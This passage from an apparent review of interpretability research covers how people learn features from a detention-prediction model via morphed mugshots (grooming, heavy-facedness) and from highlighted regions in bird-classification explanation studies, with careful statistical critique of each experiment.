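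She would probably do worse on the pairs in this experiment. Some of the model's accuracy comes from the fact that judges jail men more often than women, which doesn't help when both defendants are men. Sex, age and race alone predict judges' decisions with an AUC of 0.56, and the matching removes most of that information.

In a smaller experiment, Ludwig and Mullainathan showed real mugshots, in pairs matched by sex and race, to 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society. The model's AUC on the 360 observations from that experiment was 0.576. This estimate is rough, with a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, and it also compares defendants across pairs, not just within them. If it is about right, someone who had learned the model perfectly would score 57.6% on matched pairs, and the 51.4% that participants achieved should be judged against that ceiling.

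The ceiling applies only to people who use just what the model has learned. The 15 practitioners' guesses had an AUC of 0.572, almost the same as the model's, and combining the two sets of predictions gave 0.607. The practitioners were apparently responding mostly to different things in the photographs than the model was. A person can therefore score above the model on real mugshots, but only by using something the model hasn't learned.

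The two scores can be put on the same scale with one assumption. Let a be the share of pairs on which a person agrees with the model, and c the share on which the model is right about the judge. If she is as likely to agree with the model when it is right as when it is wrong, then she is right about the judge when she agrees with a correct prediction or disagrees with an incorrect one:

accuracy = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c) = ½ + 2(a − ½)(c − ½)

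The table shows what this gives for the two values of c.

| Agreement with the model | Accuracy about judges if the model is right on 57.6% of pairs | Accuracy about judges if the model is right on 62.5% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 59% | 51.4% | 52.3% |
| 67% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| 80% | 54.6% | 57.5% |
| 100% | 57.6% | 62.5% |

Someone who agreed with the model on 67% of real matched pairs would be right about the judge 52.6% of the time. Conversely, 51.4% accuracy about judges corresponds to agreeing with the model on about 59% of pairs, or about 56% if the model is as accurate on these pairs as on random pairs. Measured as agreement with the model, the difference between real and morphed faces shrinks from nearly 16 points to between 8 and 11.

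Even that conclusion may be too strong, because the 51.4% is an average over 40 trials during which people were still getting feedback. If accuracy had risen steadily from 50.0% to 52.8%, the average would be the same. When the model is right on 57.6% of pairs, predicting judges with 52.8% accuracy corresponds to agreeing with the model about 68% of the time. So people could have learned as much about the model from real mugshots as others learned from morphs, and still have had this low average. They probably didn't, since real faces differ in many ways and judges' decisions are unreliable feedback, but the comparison can't rule it out.

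The assumption behind these conversions could also be wrong. People may agree with the model mostly on pairs whose predictions are very different, where the model is also most often right. In that case, a given accuracy about judges would correspond to less agreement than the table shows, and the difference between real and morphed faces would exceed 8 to 11 points.

Morphed pairs also come from opposite ends of the model's range, whereas two real defendants of the same sex, race and age will often have similar predictions. A fair comparison would therefore require both changing the answer key for the real photographs and choosing real pairs with gaps in predicted risk as large as those in the morphed pairs. Training a group on such pairs, with the model's predictions as feedback, would show how much the morphing itself contributes.

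The rise among the 54 participants doesn't have these problems, because the same people gave the early and late answers, and the answer key, the kind of picture and the 100% ceiling stayed the same. General practice could explain a rise in some tasks, but in a forced choice between two faces it helps only someone who has found a difference that correlates with the right answer. The rise therefore shows that participants learned to predict the model on these faces, which the comparison between 51.4% and 67% can't show.

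### Would it carry over to photographs?

Participants may have reached 67% by learning one of the generator's side effects, such as slightly smoother skin in every face with a lower prediction. This would also help them judge new pairs from the same bank, so a rising learning curve can't rule it out.

A transfer test on real photographs could rule this out, but none of the eleven tasks that Ludwig and Mullainathan list in the working paper is such a test. The closest one reverses the order. People practised on real mugshots that came with criminal records, then chose which of two defendants with morphed faces to detain. Its purpose was to find out whether appearance affects people's own decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan instead use verbal descriptions to link the pairs to real photographs. Participants described the differences they saw, and their descriptions pointed to how well-groomed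 and, with a second set of pairs, how heavy-faced a defendant looks. Other people rated real mugshots for those features.

A direct transfer test would need far fewer people if researchers scored answers by the model's predictions instead of by what judges did. Suppose that trained people agreed with the model on 67% of real pairs and untrained people on 59%. Scored by what judges did, the table implies that the trained group would get 52.6% right and the untrained group 51.4%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 27,000 answers from each group, or 680 people with 40 trials each. Scored by the model's predictions, the difference would be eight points, and about 600 answers per group would be enough. That would take 16 people per group if they all learned at the same rate, and a few dozen if they didn't.

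## Mugshot pairs: naming the feature and checking it against the model

By the end of the morphed pairs, participants could often pick the face with the higher prediction, but Ludwig and Mullainathan still needed to describe the feature in words. They didn't trust themselves to do it, because they would think of something if they studied the faces long enough, and nobody could tell whether the idea came from the faces or from them. They compare this to the Rorschach test, in which a person says what an inkblot resembles. The blot doesn't depict anything, so the answer comes mostly from the viewer.

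The researchers acknowledge that an idea could begin as projection and still be useful. But it would not be evidence of what the model uses, and another team following the same steps might come up with a different idea. The researchers therefore had outsiders name the feature and later rate real mugshots.

### Turning comments into a feature

Common words in the 54 participants' descriptions included "shaved", "cleaner", "length", "shorter", "moustache" and "scruffy". Ludwig and Mullainathan removed filler words and words that only described the task, such as "jailed" and "judge". They then asked three research assistants, who did not know the study's findings, to devise categories that covered all the comments. On average, an assistant put a comment into 5% of the categories, so chance agreement would have been about 5%. But when one assistant put a comment in a category, another did the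 same 60% of the time. A comment counted toward a category only if at least two assistants had put it there.

By this count, nearly 40% of participants described how well-groomed the defendant looked. That agreement doesn't answer the inkblot objection by itself, since many people see a bat in the same inkblot, and participants may have arrived believing that judges jail scruffy people. The age trial is more helpful because most descriptions of the age-morphed faces mentioned age or hair colour, so people don't see grooming in every pair of synthetic mugshots. However, nobody had told those participants that the task was about judges. A better control would give people the detention instructions with faces morphed in random directions, much as Colin and colleagues used a saliency map computed without the model. If they mentioned grooming as often, the instructions or the generator would be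 a more likely source than the model.

Ludwig and Mullainathan also checked whether participants' answers depended on which pairs they saw. For participants who had named grooming, they looked at others who shared at most 21 of their 50 pairs. Of those others, 31% also named grooming, compared with 35% of participants overall. This is a weak test, because two random selections of 50 pairs from a bank of 100 share 25 on average, which is only slightly more than the cutoff of 21.

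The 35% figure may help explain the learning curve. The 67% accuracy could have come from one-third of participants answering perfectly while everybody else guessed, and 35% is close to one-third. This may be a coincidence. Comparing the scores of people who named grooming with those of people who didn't would settle whether it is.

A harder problem is that "well-groomed" is broader than most of the words it summarizes. "Shaved", "length", "shorter", "moustache" and "scruffy" could all describe facial hair, and the comments might have been much the same if the model responded only to beards. In *The Measurement Revolution*, a review of how economists use AI to measure things, Dell and Rambachan (2026) treat defining the concept as a separate stage of research. After a procedure has produced a name, researchers still have to say what the concept means, what it should correlate with and what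 it should be distinct from. Here, they could check whether grooming still correlates with the model's predictions among women, or among men without beards.

### Rating real mugshots

Ludwig and Mullainathan next asked 343 workers on MTurk, another online platform, to rate 32,881 real mugshots for grooming on a nine-point scale. They collected 192,280 ratings, an average of 10.8 per photograph in the set used to measure the model's accuracy and 3.2 per training photograph.

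They then tested how well the average ratings predicted the model's output on the 9,604 photographs in the first of these sets. The ratings accounted for 2.47% of the variation in the model's predictions (R² = 0.0247). When grooming was one standard deviation higher, about one point on the scale, the predicted probability of jail was 1.74 percentage points lower. Adding all the other measured features, including sex, age, race and skin tone, raised the R² to 0.2361 but changed the coefficient on grooming only slightly, from −0.0172 to −0.0153 per point, so grooming was not just a proxy for those features.

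Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that the ratings would be unrelated to the predictions if participants had only imagined the difference in grooming. This test is too easy to pass, because with 9,604 photographs a correlation of just 0.02 is statistically significant, and many facial features are slightly correlated with each other. The actual correlation is 0.16, which is well above 0.02 but still modest. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, someone who compared two random mugshots and always picked the person with the lower average grooming rating would pick the one with the higher prediction ½ + arcsin(0.16)/π of the time, or about 55%.

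Noise in the ratings accounts for some of this weakness. Two people's ratings of the same photograph correlated at only 0.14. An average of k ratings is more reliable, and the standard formula, 0.14k/(1 + 0.14(k − 1)), gives a reliability of 0.64 for 10.8 ratings. Dividing 0.0247 by 0.64 suggests that perfectly measured grooming would account for about 3.9% of the variation. The low agreement also bears on whether the feature is legible. Many participants named grooming as the difference between two versions of one face, but people agree much less about how well-groomed a particular stranger looks.

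Grooming alone is also unlikely to explain the morphed pairs. The predictions for the two faces in the illustrated pair are 28 points apart. Among real mugshots, the full range of the nine-point grooming scale corresponds to a difference in predictions of 8 × 1.72, or about 14 points. Correcting for noise in the ratings raises this to about 22. Unless the model responds more strongly to grooming in synthetic faces than in real ones, the morphing must have changed something else that affects the prediction.

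### Holding grooming constant

To find out what else the model was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan needed new pairs that differed in predicted detention but not in grooming. The obvious method is to remove grooming from the direction in which the face moves. Let ∇m be the direction in latent space that raises predicted detention fastest and ∇h the direction that raises grooming fastest. A small step along

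∇m − [(∇m · ∇h) / ‖∇h‖²] ∇h

raises predicted detention and leaves grooming almost unchanged.

Nobody has rated the synthetic faces for grooming. Making a pair takes hundreds of steps, and people would have to rate new faces at each step before the next could begin. The alternative is to train a model to predict the ratings and hold its prediction constant. But Ludwig and Mullainathan's grooming predictor is off by an average of 0.63 points, compared with about 0.8 points for guessing the average rating for every photograph, if the ratings are roughly normally distributed.

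The errors wouldn't cancel out, either. Suppose the grooming predictor detects a long beard but not greasy hair, and the detention model responds to both. Holding predicted grooming constant prevents the beard from growing, but each step toward higher predicted detention still makes the hair a little greasier. After hundreds of steps, the two faces would have the same predicted grooming but plainly different hair, so participants would name grooming a second time.

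Ludwig and Mullainathan changed the training data instead. They matched each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same grooming rating, and trained a new detention model on these matched cases. In this data, grooming doesn't help predict who was jailed, so the model should not learn to use it. They also matched defendants on skin tone, which is correlated with grooming.

This method depends on the ratings too. With 3.2 ratings per training photograph, the formula above gives a reliability of only 0.34. If jailed defendants are less well-groomed on average, a jailed and a released defendant with the same noisy rating will still tend to differ in true grooming. Matching on ratings this noisy would remove only about a third of the true difference between the two groups. This may be why Ludwig and Mullainathan noticed subtle differences in grooming, and perhaps in age, in some of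 the new pairs.

Another 52 participants each saw 50 of the new pairs. This time, common words in their comments included "big", "wider", "rounded", "jaw" and "head", and about 22% of the comments referred to a heavy or full face. When 343 workers rated real mugshots for this feature, the R² between their ratings and the model's predictions was 0.0384. The model's prediction was 2.17 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in rated heaviness.

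Heavy-facedness accounts for more of the model's output than grooming does, even though participants named grooming first. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that the order of discovery depends on how noticeable a feature is as well as how much it matters. A missing beard is easier to spot than a slightly wider jaw. If they had stopped after one round, they would have missed heavy-facedness.

The second feature, heavy-facedness, hardly overlaps with grooming. Together, the two have an R² of 0.0603, close to the sum of their separate values. Heavy-facedness also raises the R² more than features that psychologists had already proposed. Adding ratings of attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness to sex, age, race, skin tone and grooming raises the R² from 0.2310 to 0.2337. Including ordinary people's guesses about whom the judge had jailed brings it to 0.2361, and adding heavy-facedness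 then raises it to 0.2727. Participants who were only projecting would have been unlikely to find a feature that adds so much more than the established ones, so this result is the study's best answer to the inkblot objection.

### What people in the courts already knew

People who work in courthouses might already know about the two features, even if researchers don't. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked the 15 staff members at the public defender's office and legal aid society how judges decide whom to detain. The staff talked about criminal records, and about judges misunderstanding the law and failing to appreciate the social circumstances behind a record. Nobody mentioned any aspect of the defendant's appearance except race.

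After guessing about real mugshots, the practitioners described what they thought mattered in a defendant's appearance. A few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face, but they named other features more often. This is also relevant to projection, because grooming was the most common answer among people who saw morphed pairs but not among the practitioners. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two groups differed in experience as well as in the pictures they saw.

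The practitioners might have been using the two features without naming them, so Ludwig and Mullainathan also compared the practitioners' guesses with the ratings. The guesses accounted for 1.65% of the variation in judges' decisions and the two features for 1.31%. Together they accounted for 2.46%, compared with the 2.96% expected if they didn't overlap at all. The practitioners were therefore mostly responding to something else, though 360 guesses are too few to measure the overlap precisely. These practitioners defend people in court, so a judge or prosecutor might have answered differently.

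### Changing the feature on purpose

In a further experiment, Ludwig and Mullainathan changed the named features directly by morphing synthetic mugshots to look better or worse groomed, or more or less heavy-faced. They gave each mugshot a randomly chosen charge and criminal record, then asked Prolific workers which of two defendants they would detain if they were the judge. The workers were more likely to detain defendants with worse records, which suggests they took the task seriously. They were also more likely to detain defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. The effect of grooming was as large as that of moving a defendant 4 percentile points in the distribution of predicted rearrest risk, and the effect of heavy-facedness was as large as that of moving a defendant 6 points.

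A well-groomed defendant might also behave more confidently in court or speak more persuasively, but neither could affect the workers, who saw only a picture and a record. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that the workers are not judges, and that only a field experiment could establish what judges respond to. They suggest, for example, improving some defendants' grooming before their hearings.

The experiment measures people's reactions, so it does not test whether the detention model uses grooming. Researchers could easily test this by running the model on both versions of each face and measuring how much the prediction changes. The generator can change other features too, so a cleaner test would be to edit real photographs, only removing a beard or tidying the hair.

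### How much the names explain

Together, the measured features account for about 27% of the variation in the model's predictions, up from 22.3% without the two new ones. The 27% is an underestimate because the ratings are noisy. It would also miss any effect that depends on another feature, such as a beard that raises the prediction only for young men. Still, most of the variation probably comes from features that no one has named yet. Ludwig and Mullainathan say more rounds could find further features, but each round requires matching defendants on every feature found so far, and they don't know how many rounds they could run before the matching stops working.

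The named features do better at explaining judges' decisions. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a measure called completeness, which divides a simple model's improvement over a naive guess by the best achievable improvement. For judges' decisions, the two new features have an R² of 0.0061, all the measured features together have 0.0218, and adding the image model's prediction raises this to 0.0387. Taking the last figure as the best achievable, the two new features are 16% complete and all the measured features are 56% complete, so named features account for a little over half of the variation in judges' decisions that the combined predictor explains.

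Once Ludwig and Mullainathan control for the model's prediction and the other features, grooming no longer predicts judges' decisions (the coefficient is −0.0022, with a standard error of 0.0051, compared with −0.0198 for grooming alone), as one would expect if the model already captures whatever judges respond to in grooming. Heavy-facedness still predicts their decisions (−0.0111, with a standard error of 0.0037), so the model captures it only partly. Ludwig and Mullainathan treat this as a bonus, because the procedure led them to something about judges that the model had missed. But for anyone who wants to know what the model relies on, it means that the name people chose also covers something that judges respond to and the model doesn't capture.

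If a model responded only to clear skin, its predictions would also correlate with grooming, and participants might well describe clearer skin as "cleaner". Ludwig and Mullainathan ruled out some alternatives, though controls can only cover those that somebody has thought of. Grooming and heavy-facedness both remained correlated with the model's predictions after controls for drug arrests and for how mentally healthy and well-off each defendant looked. The correlation with heavy-facedness also held after a control for having a baby face, which earlier mock-trial studies had linked to legal decisions.

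### Later uses, and naming by machine

Other researchers have since applied the approach in other fields. Dell and Rambachan describe a 2026 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, who morphed electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity) and found a new feature that predicts sudden cardiac death. Baron and colleagues used child-protection investigators' case notes to generate hypotheses about what the best investigators do differently. Dell and Rambachan call these results and the two mugshot features validated discoveries. Dell and Rambachan are not entirely outside observers, since Rambachan has written with both Ludwig and Mullainathan.

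Independent replications of the mugshot study are harder to find. CitEc, an index of citations in economics, lists a few dozen works that cite Ludwig and Mullainathan, but none is identified as a replication in its title. The set-aside arrests used for confirmation came from the same county, so it is unclear whether people shown morphs from another court system would name the same features.

Dell and Rambachan also take a different view of the inkblot problem. In their account, it doesn't matter whether a hypothesis came from an expert's hunch, a language model's suggestion or anything else, as long as researchers test it on data that played no part in producing it. That test works for a claim about judges, but a claim about the model needs a different one, because a feature can predict judges' new decisions very well even if the model doesn't use it.

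A machine can name the feature if the source of the name doesn't matter. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented VisDiff, an early system that does this. VisDiff draws 20 images at random from each of two sets, writes a caption for each image, and has the language model GPT-4 list what is more often true of the first set. A second model then scores every image in both sets against each suggestion, and the system ranks the suggestions by how well they separate the sets. The captions and suggestions replace the 54 participants, and the scoring replaces the 343 raters.

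Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on image sets with known differences, such as people doing yoga in the mountains and people meditating there. On the 50 hardest comparisons, its first suggestion scored 61%, with half marks for a partial match, and the best of its first five scored 80%. But they built these comparisons from pairs of written sentences, so words could easily express every difference. Mugshots would be harder because a caption such as "a man in front of a grey wall" fits nearly all of them, and a language model that reads only captions can't find a difference the captions leave out.

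Newer systems can compare two images directly, which is closer to what the participants did. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) gave vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, an original image and an altered one and asked them to compare a particular attribute. Having both images usually helped, but some models still missed the change and answered according to what such a picture normally shows. This machine version of the inkblot problem occurred even though the question specified where to look, so naming an unknown difference should be harder.

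Automating the pictures as well brings another risk. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) used an image generator to make people in photographs look innocent or criminal. A classifier could tell the two versions apart about 97% of the time, but the "criminal" versions often contained booking placards, text and mugshot backgrounds. The researchers had to forbid these additions in the prompt before they could study the faces. A prompted generator's changes reflect its own associations with the word "criminal", whereas morphing follows the gradient of the model under study. Participants shown pairs like these could score almost perfectly and all correctly name the placard as the difference, but learn nothing about a model of judges.

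## Bird species: pairs of photographs with the decisive region highlighted

Pairs of real photographs avoid the omissions and side effects of an image generator, but photographs of different birds also differ in pose, lighting and background. Three experiments tried to address this problem by highlighting the region of each photograph that best accounts for the model's choice between two species. Goyal and colleagues ran the first in 2019, and two later teams changed the design to fix its weaknesses. All three used the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which contains photographs of 200 species with the positions of the beak, crown, wings and other parts marked by hand.

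### Swapping cells until the answer changes

Suppose a model labels one photograph a crested auklet and another a red-faced cormorant. Goyal and colleagues look for the fewest regions of the auklet photograph that must be replaced with regions of the cormorant photograph for the model to label the result a cormorant.

The replacement happens inside the model. Its early layers turn a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, in which each of the 49 cells is a list of 512 numbers describing that part of the picture. Its later layers read the grid and give each species a probability. If f(I) is the auklet's grid and f(I′) the cormorant's, the mixed grid is

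f(I\*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here a is a list of 49 ones and zeros that marks which of the auklet's cells to replace. P rearranges the cormorant's cells so that any cell can go into any position, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. The problem is to find the a with the fewest ones for which the later layers output "cormorant".

There are more than 400 trillion ways to make five such replacements, so Goyal and colleagues make them one at a time:

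1. Try all 49 × 49 = 2,401 single replacements and run the later layers on each mixed grid.
2. Keep the one that raises the probability of "cormorant" the most.
3. Repeat with the remaining cells until the model's answer changes.

Five rounds take about 11,000 runs of the later layers. The result may not be the smallest possible edit, because the best single replacement may not belong to the best set of five. It took an average of 7.4 replacements (15% of the grid) to change the model's answer when the other species was chosen at random, and 5.3 (11%) when the other species looked similar.

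This search tests every replacement on the model itself, so the chosen cells certainly affect its answer. It is less clear what a person should look for in them. The mixed grid isn't a picture, and the patched-together birds that Goyal and colleagues print only illustrate it. Each cell also draws on much more of the photograph than its position suggests. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in the same type of network, one cell can be influenced by an area 212 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Pixels near the middle of that area usually matter most, but a box around the beak may leave out some of what the model responded to.

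Goyal and colleagues found that the boxes fell on the bird in 97% of cases. When they replaced the cormorant photograph with another of the same species, the search picked the same cell of the auklet 78% of the time. With a different species, the figure fell to 42%, so the choice of region does depend on the contrast, as it should. However, the two boxes marked the same body part in only 20% of cases, so a viewer would often have been comparing, for example, one bird's wing with another bird's head.

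### The 2019 teaching test

The participants were 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session, a student learned to tell apart two species, labeled Alpha and Bravo in the interface. The student saw nine training photographs, one at a time, next to an example of each species, and assigned each one to a species. After a mistake, some students saw the matching boxes on the photograph and on a bird of the species they had wrongly chosen. Others saw a saliency map, and others learned only that they were wrong. Each student then classified five new photographs from memory.

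Students who had seen the matching boxes got 78.8% right, compared with 74.3% for those who had seen the saliency map and 71.1% for those told only whether they were right or wrong. Goyal and colleagues report that the boxes beat right-or-wrong feedback at a confidence level of 87% and the saliency map at 51%. These levels are usually read to mean that, if the kinds of feedback taught equally well, a gap as large as the one with right-or-wrong feedback would appear about 13% of the time, and a gap as large as the one with the saliency map about half the time. Researchers normally ask for 5% or less. Goyal and colleagues say the comparison with saliency maps needs further study.

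The students averaged 6.2 sessions, which makes about 160 sessions and 800 test answers. If the answers were independent and split evenly among the three kinds of feedback, the gap of 7.7 points would have a standard error of 3.7. The 87% confidence level implies a standard error of about 5. The larger figure is plausible because the answers within a session aren't independent. A student who has found the difference between two birds will get most of the session's five answers right.

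With that much noise, a study would need about 90 students to have an 80% chance of confirming a 7.7-point gap at the usual 95% level. Delaney and colleagues similarly say that the design needs more than 100 participants, and call the results "indicative rather than conclusive". Confirming the smaller gap between boxes and saliency maps would take more than 400.

The test may also have understated what the boxes can teach, because students saw them only after mistakes. A student who got seven of the nine training photographs right saw only two explanations in the whole session, so the students who learned fastest saw the fewest.

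Goyal and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine people with no knowledge of machine learning, who each did five sessions. The participants got 72.4% right with the boxes and 61.7% without. The gain of 10.7 points is larger than the students', but it comes from about 225 answers, and the paper gives no confidence level for it. Under the same assumptions as before, its standard error would be at least six points. Without boxes, the students scored nine points higher than these participants, so the students' advantage didn't come only from knowing how to read a model's highlights.

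### Random regions and whole photographs

A participant who sees a highlighted beak still sees the rest of the bird and may learn from that instead. In *SCOUT*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) redesigned the test to prevent this and replaced the slow search with a method that finds regions from saliency maps.

For a photograph of a cardinal, with the summer tanager as the alternative, they compute three maps. One marks what counts toward "cardinal" and another what counts toward "summer tanager". The third marks what makes the model confident. They turn the tanager map upside down by subtracting each value from the map's maximum, then multiply the three together:

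d = a(cardinal) · [max a(tanager) − a(tanager)] · a(confidence)

A location scores high only if it supports "cardinal", gives little support to "summer tanager", and makes the choice easy. The highlighted region consists of the locations that score above a threshold. Repeating the calculation on a photograph of a summer tanager, with the two species swapped, gives the matching region in that photograph.

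The method includes the confidence map because the other two maps tend to cover most of the bird when the species look alike, so combining only those two wouldn't isolate a small difference. With one common network, this method processes about 26 photographs per second, while the swapping search takes nearly a minute for each. However, it infers the regions from gradients and never swaps them, so it doesn't confirm that exchanging them would change the model's answer.

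The teaching test used two warbler species, *Setophaga citrina* and the Kentucky warbler, which Wang and Vasconcelos chose because each species varies a lot and colour alone doesn't separate them. Participants first tried to classify 20 photographs, with "Don't know" as an option. They then studied 10 pairs in which everything outside the chosen regions was darkened, and answered 20 questions with two options each. In one comparison condition, the lit regions were random, though participants weren't told this. In the other, both photographs were fully lit.

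Participants averaged 95% with the model's regions, 77% with whole photographs and 60% with random regions. Everyone had answered "Don't know" throughout the first test, which Wang and Vasconcelos treat as chance level. That test mainly shows that nobody knew the names. A person might see that there are two kinds of bird and still not know which is the Kentucky warbler, and a few labeled photographs would teach them the name without the model.

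The whole-photograph condition solves this problem and makes the result more interesting than a rise from 50% to 95%. People in that condition could see everything in the highlighted regions, yet scored 18 points lower than people shown the highlighting. The highlighting must therefore have helped by directing attention rather than by supplying information, and directing attention is the part of category learning that matched pairs are supposed to make easier.

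Random regions did 17 points worse than whole photographs, so hiding most of a picture doesn't help by itself. This control would be stricter if the random regions always fell on the bird. A random patch will often show only leaves or sky, so the decisive regions' 35-point advantage over random ones may partly come from showing the bird at all, rather than from showing the decisive part of it.

These effects are large, but they come from one pair of species, and the main text doesn't give the number of participants or how much their scores varied. If the two warblers differ in one conspicuous mark that the regions exposed, the 95% result is weak evidence about other birds.

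### Matching the body parts

Vandenhende and colleagues ran the test on 155 pairs of species. They also went after the problem of wings paired with heads. They kept the swapping search but added a second network, trained without labels, that gives similar descriptions to cells showing the same body part. The search now picks the replacement that maximises

log(probability of the other species) + 0.4 × log(similarity of the two cells)

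In the paper's own measurements, the first replacement the original search chose matched body parts 17% of the time. The full new method, which also draws on several photographs of the other species, matched them 40% of the time. The 40% figure probably understates the matches, because the hand-marked point for a wing lies in one cell even when the wing covers two.

For the teaching test, they hired 25 workers on MTurk and compared three ways of finding the regions: their own, the original search and SCOUT. Workers classified 10 photographs with "Don't know" as an option, studied 10 pairs with everything but the regions blurred, then classified the same 10 photographs again without that option. The species were called A and B because a name such as "red-headed woodpecker" would reveal the answer. All three methods used the same photographs and type of network, and each used only one photograph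 of the other species at a time.

When the researchers chose the training pairs at random, workers got 80.5% right with the matched regions, 76.7% with the original search and 77.4% with SCOUT. The paper reports no significance test. If one worker did each of the 155 tasks with each method, there were 1,550 answers per method. The 3.8-point gap between the matched regions and the original search would then be about 2.6 standard errors, assuming independent answers. The answers aren't independent, for the same reason the students' weren't, so the evidence is weaker than that.

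The researchers then chose training pairs on which their method matched body parts better than the others did. Scores were 82.1% for their method, 64.3% for the original search and 62.8% for SCOUT. Because the choice of pairs favoured their method, these scores don't show which method is better in general. They can be used to estimate how much mismatched parts lower scores, because all three methods used the same photographs and only the regions differed. Vandenhende and colleagues had predicted that their method would do much better on these pairs than on random ones and that the others would do worse. The other methods' scores fell by 12 to 15 points, but their method's score rose by only 1.6. Comparing mismatched parts, such as a wing with a head, seems to interfere with learning, while making good matches more common than usual adds little.

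The three tests differ enough that their scores can't be compared directly.

| | Goyal and colleagues | Wang and Vasconcelos | Vandenhende and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26 students, then 9 others | Not stated in the main text | 25 online workers |
| Pairs of species | One per session, about 160 sessions | 1 | 155 |
| Training | 9 photographs, boxes only after mistakes | 10 pairs, the rest darkened | 10 pairs, the rest blurred |
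| Test questions per pair of species | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Accuracy with the team's own regions | 78.8% | 95% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy in the comparison conditions | 74.3% (saliency map), 71.1% (right or wrong only) | 77% (whole photographs), 60% (random regions) | 76.7% (original search), 77.4% (SCOUT) |

SCOUT's regions led to 95% accuracy on one pair of warblers and 77.4% across 155 pairs. The drop suggests that the warblers were an unusually favourable case, but the later test may also have put the method at a disadvantage. When Vandenhende and colleagues measured how well SCOUT's regions fitted the birds' anatomy, they shrank the regions to the size of a single cell, and they describe the teaching test as showing only the first replacement. Wang and Vasconcelos had found that SCOUT's two regions match each other much better when they cover 10% to 20% of the photograph.

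The larger test also has no whole-photograph condition. Every participant saw regions chosen by one of the three methods, so 10 ordinary pairs with nothing blurred might have taught people just as well. SCOUT's 18-point advantage over whole photographs remains the best evidence that highlighting helps. Nobody has tested that advantage on more than one pair of species in this series.

Later papers have treated the question as more settled than Goyal and colleagues did. Wang and Vasconcelos, for example, write that the 2019 experiments showed the boxes to be "much more effective" than right-or-wrong feedback. They also say the study was run on MTurk, although its participants were graduate students.

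Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, cite the 2019 result, without the 87% figure, as agreeing with a separate study in which explanations taught people about blood alcohol levels. They test whether AI models that accept both text and images can stand in for human participants. Of the 14 models they tried, 8 exactly reproduced the human ranking of three kinds of explanation, which a random ranking would do one time in six. But the models in this test learned from tables of numbers with anonymous column names, so the agreement is not evidence about pictures of birds or anything else.

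### Learning the bird or learning the model

All three tests scored answers against the bird's true species, so a participant could succeed without learning what the model relies on. Scoring her against the model's predictions on the same photographs would hardly have helped. She might recognise a warbler by its throat and be right 95% of the time, while the model relies on the wing and is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will still agree on 86% of the photographs (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10).

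The highlighted regions make this extreme case less likely, because a participant who never sees the throat can't learn to use it. SCOUT's results support the limited claim about the model that the regions it highlights contain enough information to tell the two warblers apart, while random regions mostly don't. But within a region, a participant may use a beak's colour while the model uses its shape, and the test scores would be the same.

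Including photographs that the model gets wrong, as Colin and colleagues did with huskies and wolves, would help show whether people had learned to identify the birds or to predict the model's answers. Vandenhende and colleagues, who paired each species with the one their classifier most often confused it with, had about 1,070 such photographs (18.5% of the 5,794 in their validation set). That is only about five per species, too few for a test on one pair but probably enough for a test across many pairs.

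*Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) describes a design that would also suit this purpose. Participants classify 10 photographs alone, 10 with hints from a model and 10 more alone, which measures each person's gain against their own starting point. The control group's only hint is the model's predicted class, which can be wrong. If people then repeat the model's characteristic mistakes when working alone, they have learned something about the model that made them worse at the task.

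One experiment did score people by whether they agreed with the model after seeing regions from the 2019 search. Delaney and colleagues review this experiment, in which Akula and co-workers compared their own method, CoCoX, with nine others. People who had seen explanations did 30% to 40% better than people who hadn't, and the 2019 method was in contention for second place. But the researchers split the 20 experts into ten groups and the 60 non-experts into another ten, and gave everyone five test items. The experts' result for each method therefore came from two people and ten answers, which is far too little to show that the highlighted regions teach people about the model.

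The standard used to judge the highlighted regions also affects how researchers improve the method. Wang and Vasconcelos criticise the original search for sometimes highlighting irrelevant cues such as the background. A background region is useless to someone learning birds, but the search selected it because putting it into the grid raised the model's probability for the other species more than any other replacement did. For someone who wants to know what the model relies on, that region may be the most important thing the search could find.

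The automatic scores used to rank these methods have the same bias. Wang and Vasconcelos count a region as correct if it contains a body part that differs between the two species, and Vandenhende and colleagues count how often regions lie near marked body parts. If a model identified gulls by the sea behind them, a method that correctly highlighted the sea would score worse than one that highlighted the beak.

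Matching body parts involves a milder version of this tradeoff. With one photograph of the other species, changing the model's answer took an average of 5.5 replacements without the similarity term and 6.8 with it. The new regions are easier for people to compare, but each has less effect on the model. They are also chosen partly by a second network that had no role in the classification.

Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, object that even matched regions sometimes have nothing to do with the bird, such as two similar patches of background. Their method uses a separate program to outline the bird, then sets the saliency score of every location outside the outline to zero. The search tries only replacements within the two birds, starting with the most important cells. This saves much computation and gives more sensible-looking explanations,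 but it also means the explanation will never show the background, even when the model relies on it. If a classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow, the method would still highlight some part of the animal.

When the highlighted regions are used for teaching, a faithful method will pass on a model's reliance on the wrong feature, because participants can learn only from what the regions show. People taught with the gull model would learn to look for the sea. They might still do well in the test, because its photographs come from the same collection and also show gulls by the sea. Their accuracy would collapse only when they saw gulls elsewhere, such as on a rubbish tip. None of the three bird experiments included such photographs, or a model deliberately trained to rely on a wrong feature. Their classifiers are unlikely to have depended mainly on scenery, since 97% of the boxes fell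 on the bird, but a wrong feature can also be on the bird, such as a pose that one species happens to adopt in most of its photographs.

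## Butterflies, black holes and moths: training on altered images

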